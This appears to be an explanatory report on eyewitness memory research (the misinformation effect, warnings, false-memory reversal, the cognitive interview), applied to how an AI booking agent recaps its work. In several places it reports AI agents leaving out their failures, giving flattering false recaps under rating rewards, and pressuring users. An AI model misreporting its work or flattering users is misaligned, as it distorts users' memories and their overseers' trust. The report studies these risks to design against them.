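In 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus told some participants that an inexperienced police cadet had written the account they were given. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) reports that this mild warning weakened the effect when it came before the account, but not after it. Higham and colleagues (2017) suggest that early warnings work because people can look for false details as they read.

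Later research found more favorable results for late warnings. Blank and Launay combined 25 studies in which people heard a warning just before the memory test. The table gives the average share of correct answers in the experiments that allowed a full comparison.

| Group | Misled details | Control details | Misinformation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.5% | 74.7% | 23.2 points |
| Warning just before the test | 63.3% | 71.4% | 8.1 points |

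By this measure, the warning removed about two-thirds of the effect. Blank and Launay also report a smaller reduction, to 43% of the original size. This figure comes from odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right answer on control details with the odds on misled ones. With a warning, the ratio fell from 3.40 to 1.47. But a ratio of 1 means no effect, so even a perfect warning would leave 1/3.40, or 29%. The 43% figure therefore understates how well warnings work.

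Someone who distrusts the account can pick the stop sign on a two-choice test by rejecting the yield sign, even without remembering which sign they saw. This can't explain much of the benefit of warnings, because few of the experiments used such a test and warnings helped about as much when people had to produce the detail themselves. At least some of the original memories must have survived.

The benefit of warnings ranged from none to complete protection. Warning people that an account might contain errors was not reliably less effective than telling them it definitely did, although there were too few studies to rule out a difference. Discrediting the source made no reliable difference either. In three studies, the researchers also explained why they had planted the errors, and no reliable misinformation effect remained. The "written by AI" label that failed to protect readers of summaries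 doesn't mention errors or explain why there might be any.

Warnings can also make people doubt things they remember correctly, which psychologists call the "tainted truth" effect. In the table, people who heard a warning did 3.3 points worse on control details, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for an agent whose recaps are mostly accurate. Suppose a share *q* of the details in a recap are false, and the true ones behave like control details. A warning then improves accuracy overall only if

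11.8*q* > 3.3(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be above about 22%. An agent that gets nine details in ten right could therefore make its users' memories slightly worse by attaching a warning to every recap.

### Reversing false memories of whole events

A warning before a test comes too late for someone who has already formed a detailed false memory over several conversations. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tested whether interviewers could undo such memories. With parents' help, they suggested two invented childhood events, such as getting lost or being in a car accident, to 52 participants. After three interviews, the rate of false memories was 27% under mild suggestion and 56% under strong. *Unringing the bell*, a paper on debriefing people after such experiments, explains that the strong version included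 guided imagery, praise for any details and encouragement to try harder.

The researchers then used two techniques, according to a University of Portsmouth statement (2021). They reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and asked where each of theirs had come from. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeated questioning can create false memories and asked them to reconsider. The false memory rates fell to about 15% and 25%, close to their level at the first interview. Memories of true events changed much less. A year later the rate was 5%, but by then the researchers had told participants which events were false.

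Participants received the techniques one after the other, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The new interviewer may have helped too, because people could drop a story without contradicting the person who had encouraged it.

A similar method failed when the suggestion seemed to come from the participants themselves. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) asked people which of 20 events had happened to them as children. A week later, the researchers showed 294 participants a list of five events and told them they had confirmed all five, though each had denied one, such as breaking something valuable in a shop. Of these participants, 18.4% now reported believing in or remembering the event they had denied.

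The next day, about half the participants watched a video about memory errors and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard and imagined. Afterwards, 25.5% of them accepted the false event, compared with 25.2% of an untrained group. Most of those who accepted it believed it had happened but didn't claim to remember it. The rates of reports with added details were 13.1% in the trained group and 11.5% in the untrained group. The researchers had hoped the training would halve these rates, but it is unlikely to have done so.

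Advice to distrust other people's stories gives you no reason to doubt something you apparently said yourself. For example, it wouldn't help the Lisbon traveller question a false claim that they had called the afternoon flight "fine". Cochran found that altered answers were no more persuasive when people thought the answers were their own, but falsehoods attributed to the person being misled may be harder to undo.

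Teaching people about memory has helped them remember details of an event they watched somewhat better. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments by Spearing and others in which an educational video raised accuracy on details people had been misled about from about 59% to 64% and from 56% to 62%. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) adds that people who received such instructions were less overconfident when they felt most sure. The accuracy gains are about half the average gain from a direct warning.

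### When recalling the event first backfires

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found in *Recalling a witnessed event increases eyewitness suggestibility* that taking a memory test before receiving a false account made people more susceptible to it. They had expected the test to protect people, because recalling an event usually strengthens memory of it.

Thirty-six students watched a 40-minute episode of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant, while the other half played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone heard an eight-minute account that the researchers introduced as a recap. Of the 24 details covered by the questions, the account repeated eight correctly, left out eight and changed eight. For instance, it replaced the terrorist's syringe with a rag soaked in chloroform. All the students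 then answered the 24 questions about the episode.

Students who had taken the early test gave the false details about 20 percentage points more often than the others. The increase was about the same among sixty older adults.

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich then asked 48 other students to report everything they remembered in answer to each question, whether it came from the episode or the recap. Those who had taken the early test recalled the false details more often, by 21 percentage points, but recalled the corresponding true details about as often as the others (54% against 52%). When the recap left a detail out, the early test raised correct recall by 13 points. A false detail in the recap therefore cancelled the early test's benefit, and the test also helped people learn the false detail.

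One explanation is that a question draws attention to a detail, so someone who has just tried to remember how the terrorist knocked out the flight attendant will listen closely when the recap mentions it. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich also suggest that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to disrupt, but they call their evidence for this tentative.

Asking people an open-ended question about the event may avoid the problem, because they might not mention the details that the later account gets wrong. The problem also may not be general. In *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, the meta-analysis of 480 studies, earlier testing made no reliable difference to the size of the misinformation effect.

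A warning can remove some of the added risk. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment by Jessica Karanian and others in which people warned before they encountered the false information made fewer errors, even after repeated testing. Warnings given afterwards have to come soon. In one experiment, a warning given shortly after the false account reduced the extra suggestibility caused by an early test, but it no longer did when the researchers delayed both the warning and the final test by 24 hours. An agent that corrected its recap the next day might therefore be too late.

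### Interviewing without leading

The cognitive interview, which Edward Geiselman, Ronald Fisher and their colleagues developed in 1984, is a method of helping witnesses remember without suggesting answers. The interviewer first lets the witness describe the event without interruption, then asks open questions about it. The original method also gives the witness four instructions:

- Picture the surroundings and recall how you felt at the time.
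- Report everything, even details that seem trivial.
- Describe the event in a different order, for instance from the end.
- Describe it from another person's point of view.

The first instruction is based on the finding that people remember more when the conditions resemble those of the original event. The others give people several ways to retrieve the same memory.

*The cognitive interview*, a 1999 meta-analysis, covers 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 interviewees. People gave more correct details in a cognitive interview than in an ordinary one, by 0.87 standard deviations, but also more incorrect ones, by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in a cognitive interview reports more correct details than about 81% of people in an ordinary one, and more incorrect details than about 61%. Accuracy, the share of reported details that were correct, was almost the same in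 both kinds of interview.

Horry and colleagues (2020) describe the same pattern for a written version that witnesses complete on their own. The rise in both kinds of detail suggests that people become more willing to report things they are unsure of. Horry and colleagues also think the written version could protect memory from later distortion, which would fit the idea that open recall is safer than a list of specific questions.

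A full cognitive interview can take an hour, which is too long for someone rating a hotel booking. The last instruction also seems unsuitable, because a user who imagines the booking from the agent's side has to make up what the agent did.

### Design choices for a recap

The table applies four of these lessons to the Lisbon booking.

| Design choice | Wording to avoid | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
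| Ask before telling | "The booking went smoothly, didn't it?" | "What do you remember about the booking?" |
| Avoid presuppositions | "Were you disappointed that the morning flights were full?" | "What did you think of the flight?" |
| Quote the record | "You wanted to arrive on Saturday." | "You wrote, 'I want to land before noon on Saturday.'" |
| State errors first | "Your hotel was near the river and you stayed within budget." | "I booked a flight that landed at four, but you had asked to land before noon." |

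If the agent asks an open question first, users can recall the booking before the agent's version can influence them. Asking first might also protect their judgement of the agent, since witnesses in Wells and Bradfield's experiment resisted the influence of praise after thinking privately about how certain they were. In a partial test with AI, people who gave ChatCharlie an early account remembered more a week later, but they did not hear a false account in between.

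Answering the question takes the user time, and asking it could backfire if the recap that follows is false. Asking "What arrival time did you request?" and then stating the wrong time would closely resemble the experiment with the television episode. The agent should therefore ask a general question and check its recap against the log before giving it.

An agent should also avoid grading the user's answer. In the robbery experiment, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4 respond to wrong answers with phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". This pressures people without showing them any evidence. An agent that disagrees with a user can show the relevant message instead.

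**Agents should avoid presuppositions in their questions.** The evidence is strong for human questioners, since the question about the barn led some people to report a week later that they had seen one. The main drawback is that open questions may miss something the developer wants to know. Developers and researchers already instruct AI to avoid presuppositions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), for example, describes interviewers told not to introduce assumptions or lead participants. In the small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, similar instructions to GPT-4 did not measurably improve what witnesses remembered, but neither version was meant to mislead anyone.

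Telling an agent how to behave also doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers told an AI interviewer to ask one question at a time, yet 28.7% of its turns that contained a question asked a multi-part one. Multi-part questions aren't necessarily leading, but the result is a good reason to check what an agent asks users as well as its instructions.

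**Agents should quote the record instead of paraphrasing it.** A quotation shows users exactly what they asked for, while a paraphrase can drop words such as "before noon" without anyone noticing. The video experiments with a deceptive assistant suggest that giving people access to a record isn't enough, so the agent should show them the relevant line. Ordinary software should copy that line from the saved conversation, because a language model could misquote it. Training failed in Bücken and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a false claim about what the user said could be especially hard to correct.

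Quotations make a recap longer and may reveal private information if someone else is reading. They can also make a false claim beside them more convincing, as the real class photograph did for the story about slime. The evidence for quoting is indirect because it comes from experiments on altered answers and false summaries. A direct test would compare quoted and paraphrased recaps of the same bookings. Saved records would help with all of these choices because users and developers could check recaps against them.

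**An agent should state its own errors first.** The user then hears the true account before coming to believe a more flattering one. The order matters because corrections often work only partly. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people keep using retracted information even when they remember the retraction well. A specific warning at the start reduced this influence but did not remove it.

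Users may give an agent a lower rating when it admits a mistake, although an apology might offset this. An agent could also admit to a mistake it never made, which would also be false post-event information, so it should check its admissions against the log. Agents often leave out their failures, and training could make them admit more of them, but researchers would still need to measure how an admission affects users' memories and ratings.

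**Developers can leave recaps out of what the rating rewards.** The other four choices work only if the agent follows them, and a reward for high ratings may push it the other way. Scoring only the booking messages and training the recap separately for accuracy can remove that pressure. This suggestion is based on how training works and on the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding models for correct answers instead of approval made them far less misleading. That experiment did not involve ratings given from memory.

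The drawback is that the developer can no longer use the rating to learn whether people find recaps helpful, and has to check their accuracy separately against a log of what the agent did. Asking for the rating before showing the recap would also keep a false recap from distorting the score for the booking, even if the user gives that score a week after the trip.
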